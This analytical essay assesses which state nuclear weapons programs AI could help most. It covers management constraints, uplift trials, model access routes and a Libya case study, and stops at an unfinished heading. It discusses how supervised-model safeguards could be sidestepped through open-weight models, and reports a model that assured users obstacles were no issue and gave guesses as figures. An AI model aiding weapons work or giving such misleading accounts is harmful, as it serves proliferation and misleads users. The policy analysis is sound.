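# Which State Nuclear Programs Would Gain Most from AI Assistance

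## What a nuclear weapons program needs, and how to find what holds it back

A nuclear weapons program is a state's effort to acquire nuclear weapons, or to maintain and improve the ones it already has. Ten states have built them since 1945: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. South Africa later gave up its weapons. Several other states tried for years and failed, and a larger group had the industry to try but chose not to. Now that AI models can do a good deal of the technical work of scientists and engineers, governments and researchers want to know whether AI would change that pattern, and for which states. The answer will differ between programs because they are held back by different things. For example, faster calculation would do almost nothing for a team that is waiting for uranium, though it would greatly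 help one that is waiting for calculations.

A nuclear weapons program must obtain fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), turn it into a usable weapon (weaponization), and acquire a means of delivery, usually a missile or an aircraft. These stages overlap, and a state may work on missiles long before it has a nuclear warhead to put on them. Most analysts think fissile material is the hardest part, according to *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans's 2012 study of why weapons projects succeed or fail. Of the 17 states he counts as having had dedicated projects, only India had ready access to separated fissile material at the start. In *Botching the Bomb*, also from 2012, Hymans warns that a badly run program can bungle even the supposedly easy steps, so a state with a stockpile of weapons-grade uranium may still lack a working weapon.

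### Six things a program can lack

AI might relieve a shortage of information, skill or management. Information is knowledge that people can write down, such as papers, drawings and data. Skill, or tacit knowledge, is what people learn by practice and cannot pass on in written instructions. Alexander Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* compares it to knowing how to ride a bicycle. Management covers setting goals, coordinating teams, judging results honestly and protecting specialists from political interference.

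Of these needs, a lack of information is probably the least likely to stop a state today. Hymans points out in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that most of the scientific secrets of the original weapons projects came out long ago. An AI model that only found and explained documents would therefore address a shortage that has already eased a great deal. A model could help more if it could coach a technician through a failed experiment or tell a minister that the schedule is unrealistic.

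AI can do much less about plant and material, political will, or exposure to detection and attack. Plant and material means the factories, machines and fissile material. A model can help plan a factory, but somebody still has to build it and keep it supplied. Political will is the leadership's decision to pursue a weapon and stick with it, and its absence explains much of the world's nuclear restraint. Hymans argues that few states have the bomb, though many have long had the industry for it, because most leaders shy away from the definitive decision. Montgomery likewise thinks the lack of a clear motive helped keep Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany from going beyond exploring the option.

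Exposure covers what outsiders can see and do: inspections and monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (together known as safeguards), foreign intelligence, sabotage and air strikes. AI could increase or reduce exposure. Montgomery notes that it may help analysts pick out suspicious sites, but may also help a state fake evidence that would give it cover.

Most programs lack several of these things at once, so a list of shortages does not show which one matters. The binding constraint is the shortage that actually limits a program, and relieving any other helps little. Development economists use the same idea. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) built a decision tree for finding what holds back a poor country's growth. Rodrik argues in *Diagnostics Before Prescription* that reformers with limited means should look for the most serious constraint, because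 constraints do not all bind equally.

Two complications from that literature also apply to weapons programs. First, *Beyond the Financial Crisis* (2009) explains that relieving a binding constraint produces gains only until the next one binds. Second, removing only some bottlenecks can have little effect or even do harm. On Montgomery's reading, for example, the centrifuge technology sold by the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan's black-market network seems to have slowed its customers' programs.

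### Why later projects did worse

Nuclear weapons projects launched since 1970 have taken longer and failed more often than earlier ones, though they should have had an easier time if missing information or equipment were the usual obstacle. Hymans counts seven dedicated projects launched before 1970, all of which succeeded, in about seven years on average. Ten more states launched projects between 1970 and 2010. When he wrote, three of those had succeeded, after an average of about 17 years, six had failed, and Iran's was still open. Hymans also makes a more cautious claim, that at least half of the projects launched since 1970 have definitively failed, which allows for doubtful cases such as Syria. He measures a project's length from the decision to pursue the bomb to the first successful test or, in rare cases, to when the state fields untested weapons.

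The 17-year average is less reliable than the fall in the success rate, because it rests on three projects of very different lengths: South Africa took 5 years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29.

Hymans's explanation is that rulers unintentionally sabotage their own projects. A bomb project depends on large numbers of scientists, engineers and technicians working with both passion and care, which people do when they control their own work and believe that expert judgment will count. Some states, which Hymans calls legal-rational, a term he borrows from the sociologist Max Weber, have institutions that deter leaders from overruling engineers on technical questions. In the states he calls neopatrimonial, the ruler can override every office beneath him. Officials there learn to avoid attention, sycophants get promoted, and technical choices follow political convenience. Hymans adds that the more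 such a leader wants the bomb, the more likely he is to meddle. The label "weak-institution program" fits projects of this kind, in states whose rulers have weakened or bypassed their administrative and scientific bodies.

His two main cases were Iraq, where trained scientists failed to build a bomb under a bullying overseer, and China, where a general shielded his experts from Mao and they built one ahead of schedule.

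He also considers the obvious alternative explanations. Lack of money does not explain the failures, because the states whose projects failed were on average richer per person at the start than the states that succeeded. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits nearly every other state to forgo nuclear weapons, surely helped, but its inspections and export controls had little effect until the early 1990s, and the slowdown was visible well before then. Wavering by political leaders does not doom a project either. France tested a weapon less than six years after deciding to build one, although several prime ministers in between tried to reverse that decision.

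The thesis drew serious objections in McAllister, Chase and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (2013), a set of reviews with a reply by Hymans. Matthew Fuhrmann pointed out that the Soviet Union ran the second-fastest project in history under what he considered a neopatrimonial regime. The United States ran the fastest, yet it scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on Hymans's index of government quality. Fuhrmann also thought Hymans had dismissed political will too quickly, because the speed of the American project is hard to explain without the world war. Gaurav Kampani argued that weak industry and a shortage of technical manpower could account for some of the failures that Hymans blames on meddling.

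Hymans answered that institutions "are not destiny." They create tendencies that exceptional people can sometimes overcome, and states lie along a spectrum between his two types. That is reasonable, but if one gifted manager can rescue a program in a badly governed state, the type of state predicts less than it first seemed to, and an analyst has to look at how each program is actually run. Hymans also calls his numerical measure of institutions very crude. Seventeen cases and a crude measure are enough to support a good argument that poor management often holds programs back, but not to show how much of the failure is due to management and how much to weak industry, which tends to be found in the same countries.

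Kampani also argued that rulers struggle both to motivate experts and to tell good ones from bad. Leaders are generalists, and a secret program sits outside the institutions that would normally vet technical claims. A leader could in principle use a capable AI model to check independently whether his engineers are making progress, though one who punishes engineers for bad news might also reject a model's negative assessment.

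In a 2014 article featured by the Rising Powers Initiative, R. Scott Kemp argues that nearly all states have the technical ability to build basic gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, without foreign help. He concludes that nonproliferation policy may have to focus again on states' motives. If he is right, most states do not have the bomb because they lack the political will to build it, whereas Hymans's view implies that many of those that do try will fail through bad management. The two disagree about how worried to be, but neither gives much reason to think that better technical advice would have changed most outcomes.

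### How outside technology gets stuck

Most programs get AI assistance from outside, so the history of earlier technologies that came from outside is relevant. Montgomery divides the spread of those technologies into four stages, each with its own obstacles.

| Stage | What happens | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | New users gain access to a technology | Export controls, cyber security, sabotage, monitoring, regulation |
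| Adoption | Users put it into production or widespread use | Missing tacit knowledge, the technology's own complexity, an ill-fitting organization, low absorptive capacity |
| Integration | Users alter their existing systems to incorporate it | The complexity of those systems, poor governance, weak motive, a lack of domestic manufacturing |
| Stabilization | Other actors work to contain the spread or roll it back | Arms control, stronger norms, confidence-building measures, ways of showing that a technology serves civilian ends |

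Absorptive capacity is a state's ability to put outside knowledge or equipment to use. Montgomery includes in it money, the ability to focus and experiment, and some organizational maturity. He observes that the states that seek help are often the least able to use it. Borrowed technology also depends on assumptions about conditions in the place that produced it. If the designers assumed access to precision workshops and the borrower has none, the design may not help, and it can lead the borrower to a worse approach than the one it was already taking.

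The obstacles at adoption and integration are largely shortages of skill, management and plant under other names, but the scheme adds an order. A technology can get through diffusion and fail at adoption, so news reports about who has bought or downloaded it are little evidence of whether anybody has made it work. AI gets through diffusion unusually easily because digital files are hard to control. The dispute is about adoption, where an AI model, unlike a blueprint, can at least try to answer questions about a workshop that the blueprint's designer never saw.

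Montgomery expects emerging technologies, including AI, to have a small net effect on proliferation. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog 2025) contests this forecast. Montgomery reasons that if the spread of centrifuges, a technology made for the purpose, slowed proliferation, then general-purpose tools are unlikely to speed it up. This precedent is a good guide for equipment but a weaker one for AI, because he mostly discusses AI as a means of detection and hardly considers a model that works alongside a program's engineers. He shows where to look for problems, but not that a technology able to supply some of the missing know-how would get stuck at the same point.

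### Where the time goes

History suggests which constraints tend to hold programs back. Rough arithmetic also helps when assessing a particular program. The numbers from here on are invented to keep the sums easy and describe no real program.

Suppose a project's critical path, the chain of steps that must be done one after another and so sets the earliest finishing date, takes 24 months. Analysis and planning take six of those months, and building, installing, running and repairing things take the other 18. If AI tripled the speed of analysis and planning, those six months would become two, and the project would take 20 months instead of 24, a saving of 17%.

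If a fraction *f* of the critical path is work that AI speeds up by a factor *s*, the new duration is the old one multiplied by (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*). In a 24-month program with *f* at one quarter, even infinitely fast analysis leaves 18 months of other work, so the saving can't exceed 25%. If analysis took 18 of the 24 months, tripling its speed would halve the total time. Speeding up analysis that lies off the critical path doesn't shorten the program.

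This is why counting the tasks AI can perform is a poor way to forecast the gains from AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a study of automation in ordinary jobs, similarly concludes that when production steps depend on one another, the share of steps exposed to AI can be misleading, because the gains also depend on how the steps are arranged.

This calculation may understate AI's benefit because it treats the 18 months of physical work as fixed. Better analysis might prevent a mistake that would otherwise force the team to build something twice. Avoiding one four-month rebuild would cut the total from 20 months to 16 and double the saving to a third of the original time. A program that loses a lot of time to avoidable errors could therefore gain more than the time AI saves on desk work, provided that somebody acts on the analysis.

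### What happens to the chance of success

For a program that may never finish, a second calculation uses probabilities instead of time. It assigns the program separate scores between 0 and 1 for information, skill and management, treats each score as the chance that the program gets that part right, and multiplies the three.

The idea that one weak part can spoil the whole comes from economics. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) modeled production processes in which a mistake in any of several tasks can reduce the product's value. The theory is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

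A program with weak institutions might score 0.8 for information, 0.4 for skill and 0.1 for management. Its chance of success would be 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.032, or about 3%. A mid-level program that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7 would have a chance of 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.441, or about 44%.

| Invented case | Chance before | Chance after | Proportional gain | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak program, skill rises from 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.032 | 0.056 | 75% | 2.4 points |
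| Weak program, management rises from 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.032 | 0.160 | 400% | 12.8 points |
| Mid-level program, skill rises from 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.441 | 0.567 | 29% | 12.6 points |

Management is the weak program's main constraint. Perfect information would raise its chance of success only to 0.04, and a large improvement in skill would raise it to 0.056, while merely adequate management would multiply its current chance by five.

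Better skill helps the weak program more in proportion but the mid-level program more in absolute terms. It raises the weak program's chance by 75%, or 2.4 percentage points, and the mid-level program's by 29%, or 12.6 percentage points. The absolute gain is larger for the mid-level program because each extra point of skill is worth the product of the other two scores, which is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the weak program and 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 for the mid-level one. Skill therefore helps more where the rest of the organization can use it. Hymans found a similar pattern with foreign help, which could "supercharge" well-managed projects but did far less for badly managed ones.

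Relative and absolute increases in a program's chance of success are both valid measures, but they are useful for different questions. AI could nearly double a weak program's chance of success and still leave it with a 94% chance of failure. Estimating how many additional nuclear states AI might produce requires the absolute increase.

The product leaves out plant and material, political will, and exposure. If each program had only an even chance of both obtaining its material and escaping attack, every absolute gain in the table would halve, but the proportional gains would not change. This is another reason to distrust proportional gains quoted without the absolute ones.

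Multiplying the scores may also overstate how much AI would help. Under multiplication, better skill raises the weak program's chance by three quarters even though its management is still very poor. If the program's chance instead equaled its lowest score, as a strict reading of "binding constraint" implies, better skill would add nothing until management improved. Real programs probably fall somewhere between the two.

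A deeper problem is that the sum treats the three scores as independent, when they clearly affect one another. Bad management drives skilled people away or keeps others from getting the practice they need to become skilled. If a program's staff are afraid to report a failed test, AI advice may bring little of the improvement shown in the table.

The ties between tasks can also work the other way. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study work whose output is the product of how well each task is done. They find that automating one task changes the return to automating the others, partly because people spend the time they save on the remaining tasks. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* applies the idea to a manager who spends less time on scheduling. The equivalent in a weapons program would be a technical director with more time to check results. But AI could also hurt a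 program by giving a meddling ruler more plausible alternative plans with which to second-guess his staff.

This estimate would change most if AI made the team smaller. Suppose AI lets 40 people do the analysis that used to take 200. There would be fewer people to coordinate and fewer factions for a ruler to play off against one another, so the management score might rise along with the skill score. If management rose from 0.1 to 0.25 and skill rose to 0.7, the weak program's chance would be 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.14, two and a half times its chance with better skill alone.

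Hymans considered an older version of this idea, in which a small group of expert managers buys abroad what a huge bureaucracy used to make at home. He rejected it because badly managed projects had made poor use of what they bought. That evidence does not fully apply to automated analysis, which takes away some of a team's work, whereas imported machines give the team more to master. But a program that needs fewer analysts still needs people to build and run the plant, and cutting its specialists from 200 to 40 would not stop a ruler from bullying them.

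A smaller team would also make scientists' unwillingness to build a bomb less of an obstacle, because 40 willing specialists are easier to find than 200. Hymans observes that a leadership whose scientists do not want to build the bomb will wait a very long time for one. He cites Yugoslavia, where many of the best-trained people emigrated and some of those who remained worked against the project.

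## What AI can supply, whom it helps most, and which states can get it

The systems a program would need for AI to do the work of 160 of its 200 analysts now exist to a fair extent. In late 2026 the best models can search and summarize technical literature, write and repair software, set up simulations and interpret the output, draft project plans, and suggest why a piece of equipment keeps failing. They often work as agents, carrying out long tasks in many steps without a person directing each step.

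The AI developer Anthropic gives some examples in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Before their release, the models designed three working electronic devices, answered two open questions about black holes, and helped the company's engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. A company naturally picks successes for a launch announcement, but a large technical program would normally hire skilled people to do this kind of engineering and physics.

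Scientists' everyday use of AI is more modest. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages, and about a third of the time the scientists made follow-up requests, such as for checking or revision. If a weapons program used AI this way, most of the help would go to handling documents, where the shortage has already eased. Message counts are a rough guide to value, though, since one request for a working simulation could save more time than fifty requests to polish a paragraph.

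Models are weaker at diagnosing what went wrong in a laboratory. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests AI models by having them design their own experiments on simulated copies of real laboratories. The strongest model averaged below 50 out of 100. The most common experimental error by Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model, was to accept an explanation without running a test that could rule out the alternatives. This is a serious fault in troubleshooting, because a plant failure usually has several plausible causes.

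Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the safety document released with the model) describes a related problem. Specialists in biology and chemistry who tested the model found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and figures that turned out to be guesses. The model assured users that practical obstacles were not an issue until someone challenged it, then readily revised its plans. Users who didn't know how to challenge it caught fewer of the errors and carried the rest forward. The testers mostly used a version without the usual refusals, which may have made the problem worse.

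AI cannot supply a state with fissile material, a factory, or technicians who have run one, and it cannot help with some desk work either. Bajema and Zarka (2025) point out in *Revolution or Evolution?* that AI can directly affect a task only after someone has turned it into data or automated it, so a process that depends on the habits of a few experienced technicians gains little.

### Whether weak or strong performers gain more

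Researchers have found that AI sometimes narrows the gap between weak and strong performers and sometimes widens it. It could narrow the gap by giving weak performers knowledge they lack, or widen it because only strong performers can tell good advice from bad.

The best-known evidence that AI narrows skill gaps comes from customer service. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents who received an AI assistant in stages. With it, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most experienced and skilled became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The working paper (Brynjolfsson et al., 2023) put the gain for novice and low-skilled agents at 34%. The study is very large, but slightly less conclusive than a randomized trial because the rollout was staggered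 and not random.

A randomized experiment in Kenya found the reverse. Otis, Clarke and colleagues followed 640 entrepreneurs for five months and gave some of them a business assistant that ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. Entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups seem to have asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they acted on.

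Support agents get the same questions repeatedly, usually with known answers, and soon learn whether the customer is satisfied, whereas entrepreneurs have to choose among many sensible-sounding suggestions and may not learn for months whether they chose well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found signs that the assistant was passing on the best agents' practices, which was possible because there were successful agents to copy. Nobody had a comparable record of the right decision for each Kenyan shop.

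A weapons program contains both kinds of work. Routine calculation, software and maintenance resemble customer service, and AI should help weaker staff most at these tasks. Choosing a technical route, deciding when to abandon it and judging whether a team is making progress resemble running a business. In a program with poor managers, AI could therefore improve the technicians' work but make the big decisions worse.

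In a trial reported in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, 573 consultants attempted data science problems that were outside their expertise and that ChatGPT could not solve alone. Those given ChatGPT and training in its use scored higher than the control group on three tasks, but lower than expert data scientists. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes a randomized experiment with more than 1,000 students. It reports that ChatGPT helped close an expertise gap and that training in causal reasoning brought a separate improvement. So a user who already reasons well still has something that the model does not provide.

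How much AI helps also depends on the difficulty of the task. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 157 people of different skill levels attempted hacking exercises. In the easiest exercise, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder exercises, with or without AI, so participants must have lacked something that AI did not supply. Most of the differences were too small to be statistically reliable, but novices seemed to gain most on the first questions, where AI gave them enough knowledge or confidence to get started.

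### Novices in a real laboratory

Trials of physical work are more relevant to a weapons program, but few exist. In the largest, a biology trial, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work on standard procedures for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. About half had the internet plus the leading AI models of the time, and the rest had the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other group (6.6%) completed the main sequence, too few to show much either way. The AI group tended to get further through the individual steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

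The effect was far larger on tasks done on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that the novices' input made the results worse.

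It is uncertain how much of the contrast comes from tacit knowledge, which a model cannot supply because it can describe a procedure but cannot give anyone practice at it. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models for one task in the laboratory trial. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 31 made their final attempt with a plan that could not have worked. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. Many failures thus involved a mistake in the plan, often one that a model had encouraged, though nobody can know how many of the 31 would have failed at the bench even with a workable plan. The paper also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes.

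Most trials also tested old models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomized trial in medicine tested a model that was already 21 months old. Participants in the laboratory and hacking trials used models from 2025, and GPT-4 is even older. The trials probably understate what a novice could do with a good model today, especially where the old models gave wrong answers.

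Better models may not remove the advantage of strong performers, however. The entrepreneurs in Kenya went wrong in choosing among suggestions, and a model that gives fewer bad suggestions would make that mistake less likely. But in September 2026, Anthropic's testers still saw inexperienced users carry errors forward. A user who can't judge an answer has to trust it, and the errors that remain in a strong model are likely to be harder to spot.

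### From individuals to a state program

None of these trials involved nuclear work, and they measured individuals, not large teams. Except for the Kenyan entrepreneurs, who ran their own businesses, the participants worked on tasks someone else had set. Hong and colleagues also gave participants a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, whereas a state has to build and stock its own.

A state can also choose its people, which was not possible in the trials. About one in fifteen novices completed the main laboratory sequence without any AI. An organization that recruits several hundred people can keep those who prove capable and have them teach the rest, so a tool that improves the average novice is less useful to a large program than to one person working alone. A program more often lacks a particular kind of specialist.

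There is a little evidence that AI can help scientists work outside their specialty. For Anthropic's system card, the outside company Frontier Design Group gave five teams 16 hours to devise a way of protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, three had general microbiologists, and every team worked with an expert in using AI. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model. Five teams is a tiny sample, and none of the plans was carried out. The generalists also all had doctorates, so if the result carries over to nuclear engineering, AI would do most for a state that has many well-trained scientists but few in the exact field it needs, which does not describe the weakest programs.

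States can also retry after a failure, which changes the value of better advice. Suppose a job has ten steps that must all succeed, and each attempt at a step works 80% of the time without AI and 90% with it. These numbers are again invented, and the table assumes that attempts are independent.

| Attempts allowed at each step | Chance of finishing without AI | Chance of finishing with AI | Gain |
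|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 35% | 24 points |
| 2 | 66% | 90% | 24 points |
| 3 | 92% | 99% | 7 points |

AI triples the chance of finishing for a team with one attempt at each step. With three attempts at each step, a team nearly always finishes even without AI. AI still saves time, because a team that repeats each step until it works needs an average of 1.11 attempts per step instead of 1.25, or about 11% fewer. For a patient state with plenty of material, AI would therefore affect when it succeeds more than whether it does. A state that is short of material, or that expects inspectors or bombers to interrupt it, has fewer attempts and so gains more from getting each one right.

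The assumption that attempts are independent overstates the chances of the team without AI. People who misunderstand a problem tend to fail in the same way each time, as many of the novices in the laboratory seem to have done, so trying again helps little. A model that finds the misunderstanding would help much more than the table implies. The table also assumes that staff are not afraid to report a failed step.

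Anthropic's experience is one piece of evidence on how much AI speeds up whole organizations. One threshold in its safety policy covers AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, first-rate research teams, and the policy gives weapons development as an example of such work. In the September card, the company judged that Mythos 5.1 did not reach that threshold, partly because it had not seen AI bring a sustained doubling in the pace of its own AI progress. Anthropic employs excellent engineers, gets its own models first, and does most of its work on computers, so a nuclear program that spends most of its time building and repairing facilities and equipment should expect a smaller speed-up.

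The trials lasted weeks or months, but a weapons program lasts years, and its staff need to become skilled over that time. AI may not help with that. Wiles and colleagues found no sign that their consultants had learned anything they could use without ChatGPT. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, people who then lost it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. These experiments were short, and the tasks were very different from running a chemical plant. But a program that relied on AI to cover for untrained staff would have trouble if it lost access, and how likely that is depends on where it gets the AI.

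### Supervised commercial models

The strongest models run on their developers' computers, and customers reach them over the internet. The developers can refuse requests, monitor for misuse and close accounts. A weapons program that uses such a model leaves a record of its questions with a foreign company, which increases its risk of being discovered.

Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations doing beneficial cybersecurity or biomedical work can apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2. The company's recent safety documents give less space to nuclear weapons. The summary of findings in the Mythos 5.1 card covers chemical and biological weapons and the risks of autonomous AI, but has no separate finding on nuclear weapons.

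Even so, in August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, on a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The company reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. The partnership makes sense because the NNSA already knows which questions are dangerous, and a private company cannot easily find out when the answers are secret.

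Model safeguards of this kind should make it harder to get direct help with a weapon. In the hacking trial, half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, which slowed them down. But much of a large program is ordinary work, such as accounting, scheduling and general-purpose software, and a developer that refused to help with such work would lose its customers.

Governments can also cut off access. According to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page from the software vendor Bike4Mind, access to both models stopped on June 12, 2026, after a US export-control directive. Anthropic has since released newer versions to the public. A state that had built its engineering around a supervised model would still have to plan for losing it without warning, and its staff might by then be out of practice at working without it.

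Companies and national governments currently set the limits on who may use the strongest AI models, and no international agreement does so. Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) describes how members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons at their 2026 review conference.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. The developer cannot take the model back or see what users ask it. To run one, a state needs suitable computers and people to operate them, which is much easier than building a model from scratch.

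These models are slightly weaker than the best commercial ones. The research group Epoch AI finds that they have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index of model capability.

That average may understate how far open models lag. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, so the longer lag is probably the better guide to work that is unfamiliar to the models, such as a secret weapons program.

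Even if open-weight models lag closed ones by ten months, the best open-weight model of December 2026 would match the best closed models of February 2026, which are newer than any model used in the laboratory or hacking trials. A state that downloads an open-weight model today can therefore use, without supervision, a stronger system than the novices in those trials had. If safeguards on supervised models were the only barrier, they would delay weapons programs' access to any given level of capability by several months at best.

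This matters most for states under sanctions or close surveillance, which are the least likely to be able to use a commercial model undisturbed. They usually have to choose between a slightly older model and none, and that gap is much larger than the one between an older model and the newest.

### Models trained on a state's own data

A state can also train or adapt a model on its restricted records. This could supply experience with the program's particular machines and materials, which public models lack. The customer-service assistant worked well because it had good agents to learn from, and a weapons program with decades of test results, production records and maintenance logs has similar material for training a model.

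The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarizes a meeting of more than 60 people from government, industry and research, lists weapons research among the possible uses of AI. Its examples are simulations of nuclear explosions and studies of how weapons age and how safe they are, all areas with large amounts of accumulated data. Only states with mature arsenals have much of this data. A first-time program has no tests to learn from, and a program whose staff hide their failures will have misleading records to train a model on.

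The three routes favor different states. Open-weight models help nearly everyone. Supervised models are better and suit states that can use them openly for civilian engineering, including latent states with large nuclear industries. Restricted models favor states that already have nuclear weapons.

Little is publicly known about whether weapons programs outside the United States use AI. American weapons laboratories have discussed some of their work openly, but most other nuclear states have little reason to do the same. The Federation of American Scientists describes the research uses as what AI systems "may" do and does not attribute them to any country. It would be surprising if no other program used AI, given how cheap and useful the ordinary tools are. A program could use AI for years without outsiders noticing, because satellites and inspectors would be unlikely to detect a model running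 on a government's own computers.

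## Libya: foreign designs and machines without the people to use them

Libya tried for more than thirty years to acquire nuclear weapons, mostly by buying what it could not make, and gave up in December 2003 without having enriched any uranium. It had no AI, but it obtained foreign drawings, finished machines and resident advisers. Libya is therefore the closest historical test of what happens when a nuclear program with weak institutions gets expertise its own people could not have produced.

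Libya's nuclear effort began soon after Muammar Gaddafi seized power in 1969. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer tells its history in her half of *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club* (Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich, 2013). In 1970 Gaddafi's deputy tried to buy nuclear weapons from China. Later in the decade Libya helped pay for Pakistan's nuclear program and seems to have received little in return beyond some training. The Soviet Union supplied a research reactor, which started up in 1981 under IAEA safeguards.

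Libya hid the rest from inspectors. After the program ended, the IAEA pieced together what Libya had bought and what became of it, and published its findings in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008).

| Date | What Libya obtained | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–81 | 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger | Still in storage when inspectors checked it |
| Early 1980s to 1992 | A foreign expert to help develop a centrifuge | No working centrifuge |
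| 1986 | A mobile plant for processing uranium | Partly assembled, never operated |
| Mid- to late 1980s | Detailed designs for four other nuclear facilities | No sign of construction; the most sensitive parts were missing |
| 1991 | Centrifuge drawings and some components from A.Q. Khan | No complete machine; a UN embargo halted the deal in 1992 |
| 1997 | 20 assembled centrifuges and components for 200 more | One machine passed a test by October 2000 |
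| 2000–03 | An order for 10,000 centrifuges of a later design | Many parts arrived, but none of the rotating ones |
| 2001 or 2002 | Documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon | No sign of any work on them |

The 20 centrifuges arrived assembled, yet Libya needed more than three years to test one successfully. It then began linking machines into three small groups, called cascades, but had finished none by April 2002, when it moved the equipment for security reasons.

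Estimates of how close Libya came to a weapon vary widely. In December 2003 American officials said the program was much more advanced than they had expected. Fifteen months later a US commission on intelligence called Libya "an inept bungler." The program's last director told Braut-Hegghammer that it had been five years from the nuclear threshold, but her Wilson Center paper *Giving Up on the Bomb* calls that estimate clearly unrealistic. IAEA inspectors thought the enrichment plant alone was three or four years from starting, and Libya would also have had to find people to run it.

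In 2013 Braut-Hegghammer wrote that the program was rapidly approaching the operational stage, but by the time of *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), an article about her book *Unclear Physics*, she had concluded that it never got close. The later judgment is probably right, because it draws on more archives and interviews and fits the IAEA's finding that Libya could not design or make the components of a weapon.

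The record of the early years is thin, however. Libya told the IAEA that it had lost many documents in repeated reorganizations, so the agency could often say only that it had found nothing to contradict Libya's account. That account had already proved incomplete, since Libya's contact with Khan began about a decade earlier than it first admitted, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*.

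### Why so little of it worked

Gaddafi dismantled most of Libya's state institutions in the 1970s, during what he called a cultural revolution. Braut-Hegghammer argues that this left the country unable to plan, carry out and review a complicated technical project. Scientists often did not show up for work, and the regime couldn't simply fire them because Libya had so few. It hired foreigners instead, many of them Egyptians. Some of the Egyptians went on strike during Libya's 1977 conflict with Egypt and apparently won better conditions.

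The program also struggled with routine operation and maintenance. Sand clogged the pipes of the Soviet reactor because the staff could not filter the cooling water. Expensive laboratory equipment broke and nobody knew how to repair it. Other equipment stayed in its boxes because technicians feared the unstable electricity supply would ruin it.

Libya had some good people, but too few to run a weapons project. Egyptian experts recalled that the regime had to be persuaded to send students to the United States and Britain, but that those who went came back as a small and very capable group who understood what such a project would require.

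When Khan first offered to sell centrifuge technology, in January 1984, a senior Libyan official turned him down because the country lacked the people and industry to use it. Libya bought from him anyway in 1991, decided that the information had not been worth the price, and went back to him in 1995. Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich put the cost of the final order at between $100 million and $200 million and describe the order as far larger than any other deal Khan's network made. The regime had oil money and could arrange a foreign purchase quickly, but training a few hundred technicians would have taken years and required working schools and ministries.

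### What Khan was selling

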